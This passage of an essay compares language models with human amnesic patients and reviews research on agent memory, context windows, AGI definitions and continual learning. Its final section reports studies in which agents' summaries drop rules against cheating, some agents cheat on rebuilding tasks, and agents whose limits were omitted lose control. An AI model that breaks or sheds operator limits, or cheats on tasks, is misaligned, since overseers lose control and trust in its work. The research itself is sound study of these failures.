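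*The Lies and Falsifications of Oliver Sacks* summarises an investigation by the journalist Rachel Aviv, who found that Sacks had invented details in some of his best-known case histories. But other sources also document the diary. Macmillan's *The Diary* shows a page of it, and *Subjective experience of ‘Stream of Consciousness Impairment’ in three patients* (Servais, Gérard and colleagues, 2026) quotes similar entries.

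Sacks suggests that a person could infer their own amnesia from finding diary entries in their own handwriting. Wearing evidently knew that he had written the earlier entries, but he rejected their claims that he had been awake, because he felt that he had only just woken up. Even a complete and accurate record therefore did not help him connect one moment with the next. He might still have followed a written instruction, since it would not have contradicted how he felt.

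Most descriptions of people with amnesia do not mention this feeling of waking up. Servais and colleagues describe three more patients who had it, all with severe amnesia from inflammation of the hippocampus. One said, "It feels like I just woke up". Two of the three found the feeling strange, but Wearing and the third patient did not seem to question it. A person who finds the feeling strange may be more willing to believe what they wrote earlier.

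People with severe amnesia can act for reasons, at least while they keep those reasons in mind. Their values also appear to remain stable, though most of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices, and the original injury may change their character. They usually can't resume a plan after an interruption without help. Notes or reminders from other people can make up for some of this loss, but only if the person with amnesia trusts them, and whoever provides them gains some control over what that person does.

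## How far does a language model resemble a person with amnesia?

A language model with no added memory keeps what it learned in training but retains nothing from one session to the next, much as H.M. kept his old knowledge but not the events of the day. The resemblance is only partial, because a model can keep track of far more during a session than H.M. could and retains even less afterward than he did.

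### The comparison with *Memento*

In *Memento and Large Language Models* (January 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared models like ChatGPT to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the 2000 film *Memento*. Shelby remembers his life up to a violent attack but can form no new memories, so he leaves notes, photographs and tattoos for his future self. ChatGPT likewise had knowledge from its training, but after that it had only the text of the current conversation.

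Barak's example was the 2022 World Cup final, which took place after ChatGPT's training data ended. When he asked for a poem about the match, ChatGPT wrote one that would have suited almost any final. He then gave it a summary of the Wikipedia article, and its next poem named Lionel Messi and Kylian Mbappé and described the penalty shootout. The summary supplied facts ChatGPT lacked, much as Shelby's tattoos supply facts he can't remember.

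Barak also blamed this "amnesia" for ChatGPT's plausible mistakes, such as its attempt to prove that there are finitely many prime numbers. This part of the comparison is weaker, because the information ChatGPT needed was not newer than its training data. Euclid proved the opposite more than 2,000 years ago, so the right answer was almost certainly in that data.

Barak then argued that notes could, in theory, be enough for a task of any length. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step it uses only its internal state and one symbol on the tape, yet with enough tape it can do anything an ordinary computer can. A long task therefore doesn't require a large working memory if something records the intermediate results. Errors make this harder, but Barak points out that computer scientists have ways to compute reliably even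 when some steps go wrong. The argument does not show that a language model can write notes good enough for its own later use.

The comparison is still common. A flyingpenguin blog post, *Solving Anthropic Memory Gaps in Long-Running Agents*, mocks the AI company Anthropic for building "scaffolding around an amnesiac". Behrouz and colleagues at Google make the comparison under the heading "Current Models only Experience the Immediate Present". That phrase describes Clive Wearing better than K.C., who knew that he had a past and a future.

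### Old knowledge and new skills

A model's weights are its nearest equivalent to memories from before an injury. They contain facts, word meanings and ways of solving problems, all learned before a certain date. But H.M. also had vivid memories of his early life, and a model has no record of when or where it learned anything. In this respect it is more like K.C., who knew facts about his life but remembered none of its events. Park (2026), in *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI*, argues that models state falsehoods partly because they cannot trace what they know to a source.

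A model with fixed weights retains less between sessions than any of the patients described so far. H.M. got better at mirror drawing, and E.P. formed habits over weeks of practice. A model that does the same task in a hundred separate sessions is no better at it in the last than in the first.

Within a session, a model can often learn to do an unfamiliar task correctly after a user shows it a few examples. Behrouz and colleagues call this in-context learning and describe it as the only part of a deployed model that adapts. The improvement disappears with the examples when the session ends. Developers can also train a new version of the model on more recent text, whereas no doctor could do anything comparable for H.M.

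### The context window and working memory

Park treats the context window as a model's working memory, but the window holds far more than human working memory does. H.M. never managed to repeat seven digits. Developers measure the window in tokens, short pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. In January 2023, Barak gave ChatGPT's limit as 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, for the question and answer together. In late 2026, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, lists windows of 200,000 and one million tokens. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*.

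Text in the window also remains available after a distraction. H.M. forgot a number once his attention shifted, but a model can spend hours on something else and still use the first message of the session if it is still in the window. Psychologists would call this long-term memory. A model therefore becomes amnesic in the clinical sense only when the session ends or the window overflows.

However, a model can have information in its context window and fail to act on it. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, call this behavioural state decay. An agent might note a requirement early in a task and violate it later while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry a command that has already failed. The researchers tried to prevent this with a second model, which read the agent's latest steps at regular intervals and updated a list of facts and past attempts. It then either gave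 the agent a short reminder or did nothing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45.9 per cent of a set of command-line tasks when Claude Opus 4.6 provided the reminders, up from 37.6 per cent. Some of this gain may have come from the stronger model's help rather than from better memory, but Opus also improved by 2.4 percentage points when it provided its own reminders. Reminding the agent only at chosen times worked better than always showing it the stored information.

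Users notice a similar decline in long sessions. *Claude Code Memory*, a practitioner's guide, reports it at 300,000 to 400,000 tokens, even for models with a million-token window. The failures look like JL losing track, but the cause is different because the information may still be in the window.

### Many copies of one model

A person with amnesia has one life, and whatever they forget is gone unless someone else noticed it. But a company can run thousands of copies of a model at once, all with the same weights. Without a shared memory store, no copy can access what happens in the others, so one may struggle with a problem that another solved a minute earlier.

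Copies of a model can share information through stored notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which agents learn from their sessions and share what they have learned. A session can therefore begin with a note about something that happened only to another copy. Clive Wearing could recognise his own handwriting, but to a model, its own note looks the same as one by another copy or by a person, unless the note records who wrote it.

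### Amnesia or habit?

Park proposes a different comparison. On Park's view, a language model, unlike a person with amnesia, has never had declarative memory at all. Everything in its weights is like implicit memory, a category that includes procedural memory and other learning that people show without recalling it. The argument rests on four similarities:

- Training changes the weights a little at a time over a vast number of examples, as practice builds a habit. The hippocampus can store an event after one exposure.
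- A model spreads what it knows across many weights. The hippocampus uses a small set of cells for each memory, which keeps similar memories apart.
- Training reduces the model's errors, much as the brain's dopamine signals strengthen or weaken habits after an unexpected result. The hippocampus links things that occur together, whether or not anyone made a mistake.
- A prompt leads automatically to the next word. Recalling an event means rebuilding a whole episode from a part of it.

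Park compares a model's apparent reasoning to using an abacus. Someone who has learned the rules for moving the beads can get 17 × 6 right without understanding multiplication. If Park is right, a model is more like someone who has only ever formed habits than like H.M.

These similarities mostly concern how a model learns, and they don't show what kind of knowledge it gains. H.M. and Jon also learned new facts slowly, but they could state them, so their knowledge was declarative. A better test is whether the knowledge is flexible. H.M.'s knowledge of famous people was flexible, but E.P.'s knowledge of the sentences he practised was not.

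Current models can state facts and answer questions about them in many different wordings, which makes their knowledge look more like H.M.'s than E.P.'s. As evidence against this view, Park cites problems that models fail even though they solve closely related ones requiring the same knowledge. Park gives little weight to later successes on such problems, because developers may have added similar examples to the training data. Park also suggests a fairer test, in which a model is trained on addition and the definition of multiplication but on no multiplication problems. If the model could then multiply large numbers, Park would count this as strong evidence of explicit memory, Park's term for declarative memory.

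Other researchers compare the weights to the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, where old knowledge can survive without the hippocampus. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of the field, makes this comparison and also compares the hippocampus to a searchable collection of documents, and the prefrontal cortex to the software that decides what to store and look up. On this account too, a model without such a collection resembles an amnesic patient, who has a cortex but no working hippocampus. This account fits the evidence from patients better than Park's because it allows for general knowledge that a person or model can put into words.

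The vocabulary often causes confusion. *The AI Hippocampus* and Park both use "implicit memory" for what is in the weights. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, uses the term for the activity inside a model while it runs, which usually vanishes afterwards.

Despite this disagreement, both accounts describe models as lacking a fast store for new events. According to Park, such a store would have to retain something after a single exposure, keep similar memories separate, and recover a whole memory from part of it. A text file can already do the first, and a keyword search can do the last. Most products store memories as text, but Park's store would hold patterns of activity from inside the network.

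### How a note reaches the next session

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent stateless if it resets after each task. It calls an agent "always-on" if its current behavior depends on information it kept from earlier, even if the agent doesn't run continuously.

To give an agent persistent memory, developers usually have the agent or a background program write a note or summary and save it outside the model. In a later session, software loads the note or searches for it and adds the text to the context window, where the model can use it like any other text.

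Claude Code's documentation describes how it keeps notes between sessions. Suppose a programmer finds that some tests fail because Redis, a database program, is not running. The programmer starts Redis and asks Claude to remember that the tests need it. Claude writes this in a text file in the project's memory folder and adds a line about it to an index called MEMORY.md. Claude loses the session's context when the session ends, but the two files remain on the computer.

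On Tuesday the programmer starts a new session with a fresh context window. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever is less, but not the files the index refers to. When the programmer asks Claude to run the tests, it can see the line about Redis, open the file and start Redis first. The model itself has not changed since Monday. It is using a sentence in its context window, much as if the programmer had just typed it.

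Any of these steps can fail. If nobody asks for a note, Claude may not write one, because it saves only what it thinks will be useful later. The line may fall beyond the part of the index that Claude Code loads. Claude may not open the file, or may read the note and not follow it, because Anthropic treats such notes as information for the model rather than rules the software enforces. The programmer may also have replaced Redis with another database since the note was written.

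A patient with a diary has to remember to look in it, but Claude Code loads the index every time. An agent may also be able to check its notes in a way that a patient cannot, by comparing the note with the transcript of Monday's session if Claude Code still has it. Claude Code deletes old transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until someone edits or removes them, so this check is possible only for a limited time.

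### Four forms of memory in current products

| Form | How it affects a later session or step | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Software loads them, or the agent opens them | Claude Code, Claude Managed Agents, OpenClaw |
| Searchable stores | A search picks out entries that seem relevant | Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti |
| Summaries | A short version of earlier conversation enters the window | ChatGPT, Claude Code in long sessions |
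| Updates to the weights | The model itself changes | Research systems such as Hope |

Files suit agents that already work with folders and documents. Developers who build their own agents can add Anthropic's *Memory tool*, which lets them decide where to keep the notes. When it announced the tool, Anthropic reported that agents did 39 per cent better on an internal test of complex searches when they had the tool and also cleared old material from their context window. The figure does not show how much of the gain came from memory alone.

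Searchable stores can hold more than an agent could read at the start of each session. AAIF's overview *Agent memory* reports that Mem0 and LangMem extract information that can last across sessions, while Graphiti records relationships that change over time. Such a store helps only if the search finds the right entry. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. Its software picked six entries before the agent saw each puzzle, and the right rule was among them in only 40 of 154 cases.

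A summary can be used within one session or across several. When a long session has nearly filled the context window, Claude Code replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation can be lost, but Claude Code reloads the project's main instruction file afterwards. This summary helps the model finish the current session but does not by itself give it any memory in the next one.

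ChatGPT's memory has moved from individual notes towards summaries of many sessions. In April 2024 it began to save facts about users, mostly when they asked it to. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares that version to a person who took a few notes but forgot everything else. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that reviews past conversations and builds a picture of the user. A much more capable version followed in 2026. After a trip, for example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored.

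According to Anthropic's release notes, its Claude app replaced a daily summary in July 2026 with separate entries, sorted by category, that Claude reads and updates during conversations.

### Keeping the notes accurate

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) compares agent memory with the hippocampus, which captures experiences as they happen. During sleep, on the usual account, the brain replays these experiences and gradually builds them into the cortex. Anthropic calls it "dreaming" when Claude reviews its records between tasks and corrects its notes. These notes remain text outside the model's weights, so the process has no equivalent of building experiences into the cortex.

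Anthropic tested how its models took notes while playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. Yang Liang (杨亮, 2026) reports in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* that Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, many of them soon out of date, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 won four badges and kept only nine files (Lorica counts ten), which contained plans, strategies and rules it had tested. Claude Opus 5.5 finished the game. The newer models are better at many things besides taking notes, so the results do not show that writing fewer notes caused their success.

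In one session, however, a bad note clearly did harm. Claude had recorded the wrong location for a building and kept following the note into a trap and going round in circles. The dreaming process corrected the note by checking it against the original log, and Claude then got past that part of the game.

Better organisation can also help, though the evidence is limited. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's work, describes a test with 25 questions about company documents. Claude Opus 5 met 61 per cent of the marking criteria with both search and a set of linked topic pages, and 53 per cent with search alone. On another task, where finding a single document was usually enough, the linked pages did not clearly help.

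Out-of-date notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites an experiment in which some facts changed after an agent had stored them. An agent that added notes but never updated or deleted old ones scored 0.21, while one with no memory scored 0.31.

### Changing the model itself

Behrouz and colleagues want a language model to learn from use without relying on notes. They explain that one part of a standard model responds to each new piece of text, while the layers that hold most of the model's knowledge never change after training. Their experimental model, Hope, has parts that update at different speeds. The fast parts take in new information quickly but soon lose it, while the slow ones retain information for longer. They report promising results in tests that included learning a new language and answering questions about unfamiliar text.

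Learning of this kind can overwrite what a model already knew. It would also remove the main basis for the comparison with amnesia. A model that worked on the failing tests on Monday could know on Tuesday, without reading a note, that they needed Redis, and it might have become better at running tests. Copies that had worked on different things would gradually become different models, unless developers found a way to combine what the copies had learned.

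## Does general intelligence require the ability to store new memories?

A language model that learned from its own use would be able to store new memories, which some researchers count as part of intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities, including storing new memories. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero on memory storage.

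This is the most precise version of the old claim that intelligence requires long-term memory, with tests that specify what a system must remember and for how long. However, including an ability in a definition doesn't show that the other nine abilities depend on it.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by studying which test scores tend to correlate. Each ability contributes up to ten points to the total score.

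| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

In one storage test, the examiner introduces the AI to several fictional people, each with a job and a hobby. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the examiner starts a new session and asks, for example, which one is the botanist. Other tests use a phone number, a 3,000-word story or a named cipher. Tools such as internet search must be off.

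H.M. would presumably have failed almost all of these tests. But they mostly measure whether the AI can state or reproduce something it encountered once, so he would get no credit for improving at mirror drawing or for the famous names he learned over decades. A person could therefore score zero on storage and still have some long-term memory.

H.M. would also have lost points on tests of abilities other than memory storage. The working-memory tests include questions about a film up to three hours long, which psychologists would call a test of long-term memory. The retrieval tests include listing as many uses for a pencil as possible in a minute, and amnesic patients have done badly on similar tests of creative thinking. A person with amnesia would therefore probably not score zero on storage and ten on everything else.

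GPT-5's score of zero depends partly on what counts as the model's own memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call using long context windows in place of storage a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength compensates for a weakness. They say the same of searching a database, and suggest that real storage might come from a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. On this view, the notes that ChatGPT and Claude now keep would probably earn few points, however well they worked.

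The scores are also more than a year old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so it has no scores for models from late 2026.

### What should one zero do to the total?

A person with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in the tenth, storing new memories, would average 90 per cent. Fourati (2025) objects in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* that averaging lets strengths in some areas make up for the complete absence of an essential ability.

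Fourati's alternative uses a family of means. If the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀ run from 0 to 1, then

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, the weakest scores count for more. As p approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so our imaginary person's overall score under the strict geometric mean is zero.

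Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with one millionth. The tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, so the person now scores 25 per cent. That score depends almost entirely on the value chosen to replace zero. The person would score 63 per cent if it were one hundredth, and 13 per cent if it were one billionth.

Fourati considers the harshest means "excessively punitive" and so recommends averaging M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, rather than using the arithmetic or geometric mean alone.

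| Way of combining the ten scores | Score for the imaginary person (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 90 |
| Fourati's recommended measure | 38 |
| Geometric mean, zero replaced by one millionth | 25 |
| Strict geometric mean | 0 |

Fourati's measure gives GPT-5 only 24 per cent. Fourati argues for the measure first on the grounds that human abilities are related. Reasoning draws on working memory, for instance, and people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. Fourati adds that the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole, and that people with extremely uneven abilities tend to struggle to function rather than show high general intelligence.

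Amnesia is a problem for this argument. Test scores can correlate among healthy people even when one ability doesn't require the other, and a dissociation between the abilities can show this. H.M. had serious trouble functioning but an above-average IQ. The comparison with a machine's weakest part also depends on the task. Being unable to store new memories would severely hinder someone running an office but hardly affect someone solving a puzzle in front of them.

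Fourati also points out that 24 per cent is close to the scores of about 10 and 18 per cent that two versions of GPT-5 got on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. But the percentages measure different things, and setting the scale's floor differently could bring the 24 per cent close to many other numbers.

None of the totals describes someone like H.M. well. At a score of 90, his loss counts as no worse than being slow at simple tasks, although he depended on other people for the rest of his life. A score of 0 ranks him with someone who has none of the ten abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90 per cent overall and nothing on storage would have "a form of 'amnesia'", and they recommend publishing all ten scores. Scoville and Milner did much the same in 1957 when they reported H.M.'s IQ and memory quotient separately.

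### Does an ability have to last?

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) raises a different objection, about whether abilities last. If a model scores 70 per cent on reasoning today and 30 per cent on similar problems in a new session tomorrow, Reynolds argues, the first score measured something temporary. Reynolds defines general intelligence as a set of abilities together with whatever keeps them working when conditions change, and holds that evaluators should test for both.

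Reynolds proposes measuring lasting learning directly. The examiner teaches the system something, tests it at once, and tests it again in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days. The result is the share of its first score that the system retains. This is a sensible test of retention, but it can miss slow learning. Jon, the man with developmental amnesia, learned texts slowly but over the following week forgot none of what he had learned, so he would get a nearly perfect score.

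Reynolds's sample weights give storage only 7 per cent of the total because they rely on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in healthy people. The imaginary person with no storage would therefore score 93, higher than under equal weights. However, Reynolds reports stability separately, as the geometric mean of scores for keeping the same pattern of strengths, retaining what one learned, and correcting one's errors. Someone with perfect scores in two of these and zero in retention would score about 0.01 out of 1, again with a floor of one millionth. A high score for present ability and a very low one for stability together come closer to describing H.M. than any single total.

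Reynolds also predicts that after 72 hours, models that retain little will do worse on new reasoning problems than models that retain a lot, even if they reasoned equally well at first. Amnesia can help to assess this prediction. Reynolds states that if this doesn't happen, the account is wrong about how learning and reasoning are related.

A model that can't store new memories seems unlikely to get worse at unfamiliar problems after a three-day delay. H.M. remembered almost nothing from one day to the next, yet his scores on parts of the intelligence test held steady for decades. A model with fixed weights and no stored notes starts every session in the same state, so the delay alone can't lower its score. The score should fall only if the first test relied on something no longer in the context window.

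Reynolds also predicts, more plausibly, that better retention will improve planning and tool use more than speed or knowledge tested in a single session. That would fit the pattern in amnesia, where people lose track of long projects but can still answer questions.

### Definitions that leave memory out

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. They start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, and conclude that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

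Remembering last week's meeting is a cognitive task, but the word "almost" in the definition means a system can fail at it and still qualify. How much failure the definition allows depends on how we count tasks. We could count forgetting the meeting as one failure among thousands of successes, or we could count remembering it as part of nearly every job that lasts longer than a day.

In a comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026), a reader raises another objection to the definition, that a big enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any such test without being intelligent. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that good results on individual tasks, even correct solutions to open mathematical problems, are not the same as general intelligence.

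Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* discusses a definition of AGI with several levels. The definition requires the ability to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including planning and judging one's own work. Those who proposed it say that AI has reached "emerging" but not "competent" AGI. Levels make it easier to say that a system is intelligent in some respects and falls short in others.

People who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what current models can do. If AGI means matching everything a healthy adult can do, it requires storage by definition. But this doesn't show whether a mind without storage can reason, just as H.M.'s failure to match a healthy adult's memory doesn't show how good his vocabulary was. To find out what depends on storage, we need to return to the three readings of the claim.

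### Thinking now

The argument for the present-thinking reading is that thinking requires new memories because solving an unfamiliar problem means building on intermediate results, which people can do only if they store those results as lasting memories.

H.M. and later patients show that the intermediate results people build on need not become lasting memories, because working memory can hold them until the problem is solved. This applies to more than arithmetic, since P01 imagined rich new scenes despite having almost no memory of his own life, and patients with hippocampal damage could work out how events might have gone differently.

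Thinking in the present does not, in general, require the ability to store new memories. Amnesic patients did have trouble within seconds with four-object scenes, which may have been too large for working memory. This supports the narrower claim that a person with a small working memory needs long-term memory for large problems. A language model reaches this limit much later because its context window can hold several books.

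### Becoming intelligent

The claim that intelligence needs memory to develop is better supported, because no known patient has grown up intelligent without retaining anything. But the cases of Jon and K.A. make it very doubtful that a child needs to remember events, as people sometimes assume.

Language models don't show that intelligence can develop without storage either, because everything a trained model can do depends on what training stored in its weights. Like people with developmental amnesia, though, the models gained their knowledge without being able to recall the occasions when they learned it.

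Becoming intelligent therefore seems to require storing a great deal, but apparently not memories of particular events. This doesn't mean the storing must continue. H.M. kept his intelligence for decades after losing most of his ability to add to his knowledge, and a model keeps its abilities after training ends.

### Work that outlasts attention

The long-work reading has three steps. First, work that lasts for weeks depends on information from earlier stages. Second, that information has to be stored while the worker attends to other things. Third, it has to be stored in the worker's own memory.

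Only the last step is open to serious doubt. A builder who forgets which pipes she has replaced can check a list, and Barak's argument about Turing machines shows that a system with a small working memory and enough notes can in principle complete a computation of any length. Long tasks therefore require a record, but it doesn't have to be stored in the worker's own memory.

Notes have not enabled people with severe amnesia to continue their careers. One of Kumaran's patients had to abandon his PhD, and D.A. had to give up his profession. They could look up what they had done in their notes, but someone still had to write down the right things, find them at the right moment and understand why they mattered. How far notes can replace memory therefore depends on how much of what a worker learns can be written down.

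### Learning on the job

*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) uses amnesia to argue that AI agents need to learn while they work. People who can't learn anything new are "not highly employable for knowledge work", Herd writes. Such a person could do simple office tasks by following instructions, but even data entry goes better when the worker notices which mistakes recur. A manager can tell an ordinary worker once that two fields often get swapped, but a worker without memory needs ever longer instructions that try to cover every exception in advance.

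Herd adds that an agent may spend a lot of computing time working out how to do something, and without memory it has to repeat that work next time and might not find the answer. Agents on long projects also need to know which parts they have finished.

Herd offers employability as an intuition rather than a measurement, though it fits what happened to D.A. and the PhD student. It shows that lasting learning is useful at work, but not that a worker without it lacks intelligence. An employer might refuse to hire H.M. as an accountant without doubting that he could do the sums.

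Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, consider storage the hardest remaining gap. Khoja, who also worked on the ten-part definition, expects ordinary research and engineering to close the others, but thinks storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja and Hiscott accept that long context windows can imitate long-term memory for a while, but consider this impractical over weeks or months. Khoja gives a 50 per cent chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95 per cent by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. A model with no storage can't score more than 90 per cent, so reaching that score would require solving at least half of the storage problem.

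Others doubt that a breakthrough is necessary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a long context and stored notes can replace changes to the weights "for most practical purposes". Continual learning means learning that continues after training, and changing the weights during use is difficult because new learning tends to damage old abilities. The post reports that newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes. Claude ignored an irrelevant note about apples, while Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, always mentioned it. The comparison is small and informal, but the problem is real, because a growing collection of notes helps only if the model can tell which ones matter.

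The disagreement is partly about what an agent needs to learn. If it mostly needs facts and rules, such as where a company files its reports, a sentence in a text file is enough. But someone could have every physics textbook at hand and still not think like a physicist, because years of practice change which problems look similar and which approaches seem worth trying. On this view, notes let an agent keep track of its work without getting much better at it.

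People with amnesia can improve with practice but can't remember having practised. A model with notes has roughly the opposite problem, because it can read that it has practised but has gained no skill beyond what the notes put into words. It can still write down good strategies, as Claude did while playing *Pokémon*, and it reads far faster than a person with a diary. So a lack of skill learning may hold it back less than it would a human.

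A good test would be to give a model a textbook on a science unlike anything in its training and see whether it could criticise and extend the ideas without any change to its weights. If it could, notes might be enough even for research, but if it could only repeat and apply the ideas, weight changes would look more important.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that such changes may be closer than people assume, because models already have huge stores of knowledge in their weights and can take in hundreds of pages at once. They lack a way to move what they learn from the context into the weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* also describes continual learning as an area where people are still ahead, but argues that the field spent much of its effort on the wrong problems.

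Reynolds would ask whether an agent can still function when its notes are damaged or missing. On this test, a small drop in performance means the notes were extending an ability the agent already had, while a collapse means they were substituting for one it lacked. The test is useful for predicting how a system will fail, but it doesn't reliably show whether the ability is real. A very short-sighted person, for example, reads badly without glasses but is still really reading with them.

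### Hard mathematics and paid work

If being unable to store new memories held models back mainly in long, open-ended work, we would expect them to do much better on self-contained problems. According to Khoja and Hiscott, they did in 2025, when the best language models, working on a problem for hours, earned gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school pupils.

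Models did far worse on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. At first, the best agent met that standard on only 2.5 per cent of projects, though scores have risen since.

The mathematics results are more evidence against the present-thinking reading, since solving one problem doesn't require remembering the last. But the gap between mathematics and freelance work doesn't show that a lack of memory hurts performance on freelance projects, because they differ from mathematical problems in many other ways. They rarely have a single right answer, people judge the results, and many involve visual work such as animation or product design, where GPT-5 had clear weaknesses.

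The index may not test lasting memory much. Each project comes with its own brief and files, so an agent doesn't need to recall an earlier client. It might still lose track within a long project, or lack what a professional has learned from previous jobs, but we can't tell from the scores whether it failed for these reasons or because of poor design skills or poor vision. The scores also don't show what notes, if any, the agents kept. Better memory might explain some of the rise in scores since the index began, but so might better vision or reasoning.

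To measure what memory contributes, researchers would have to give the same model the same work with and without a memory store. The work would also have to be the kind where experience can help, such as a month of projects for one client who has firm preferences and dislikes repeating them.

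## What does persistent memory do to an agent's goals?

Persistent memory helps an agent resume a long task. Researchers have measured this benefit by giving the same model the same work with and without a record of earlier steps. But a record that carries a plan into the next session can also carry a goal that nobody gave the agent, as researchers showed experimentally in October 2026.

### Resuming interrupted work

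In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) stopped a programming agent partway through 75 repair jobs and had another agent take over. Every successor received the half-finished code, and some also received either the first agent's complete log or notes on what it had changed and tested. When the model Qwen took over from another copy of itself, it typically needed 99 steps with the code alone and 53 with a written summary. Two other models also saved steps. Without a record, a successor had to work out what the first agent had tried and why the code had changed.

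In this experiment, the notes mainly saved effort and did less for the final results. One of the models, Devstral, solved 34 per cent of the jobs with the code alone and 44 per cent with a summary, but the other two models' gains from notes were too small to be statistically reliable.

Records help more when tasks build on one another. *Leto* (2026) tested a memory system on chains of linked tasks, including sets of six purchases in which later choices depended on earlier ones. Its gain over having no memory was 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase and 7.3 at the sixth. Even so, agents with this memory completed only 18 per cent of long chains across five kinds of task.

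An agent also has to write down the right things. In an experiment in *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent moved database tables one at a time and discovered a setting it had to keep using. It then started a job lasting several hours and had to stop. To resume, it needed the job's number, how many tables it had moved, which came next, and the setting. Agents that decided for themselves what to put in a note got all four right in 20 of 20 runs with 10 tables, 15 of 20 with 50, and 1 of 20 with 200. They tended to leave out a fact that was easy to work out from the full history but impossible to recover without it. When given a checklist of facts to record, the agents succeeded every time, but someone has to know in advance which facts will matter to write such a checklist.

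### Keeping the goal and losing the limits

When agents summarize their own work, they are especially likely to leave out instructions about how they should work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied sessions that outgrow the context window, so that the model has to continue from its own summary. In one set of tasks, agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules against cheating, one of which was to stay off the internet. The rules appeared only in the opening instructions. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, and the tenth left out 1.9. Each summary drew on the one before, so agents could not recover a rule once a summary had dropped it. Agents lost these rules even though they had explicit instructions from the software to include lasting constraints.

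Claude Opus 4.6 left out about half a rule per summary on average, while GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, left out 2.7. The agents kept their goal, partly because they could reread the files they had been working on. Among the models that often needed summaries, the scores of the two with the largest context windows barely changed when they were made to summarise more often. A developer who looked only at the scores would therefore not notice that the summaries had left out rules.

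Salle and colleagues found the same imbalance in 44 real sessions between programmers and agents. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the users' requirements for what to build, but 36 per cent of their instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. The researchers suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without those instructions.

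An agent that has lost a rule does not necessarily break it. In the rebuilding tasks, the agents that cheated started cheating before their first summary, so forgetting the rules cannot explain why they began. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) gives better evidence that lost limits cause harm. It gave agents the full original context, a summary that kept the task's limits, or a summary that left them out, and kept everything else the same. None of the five models lost control with the full context or with the summary that kept the limits. Failures rose substantially only when the limits were missing. The researchers chose four kinds of task where such failures were common, so the results do not show how often they happen in ordinary use.

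Repeated summarising may also distort the facts an agent has stored. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that errors build up when an agent keeps rewriting its own memory. The paper proposes a framework but does not measure the effect.

### Goal drift within a session

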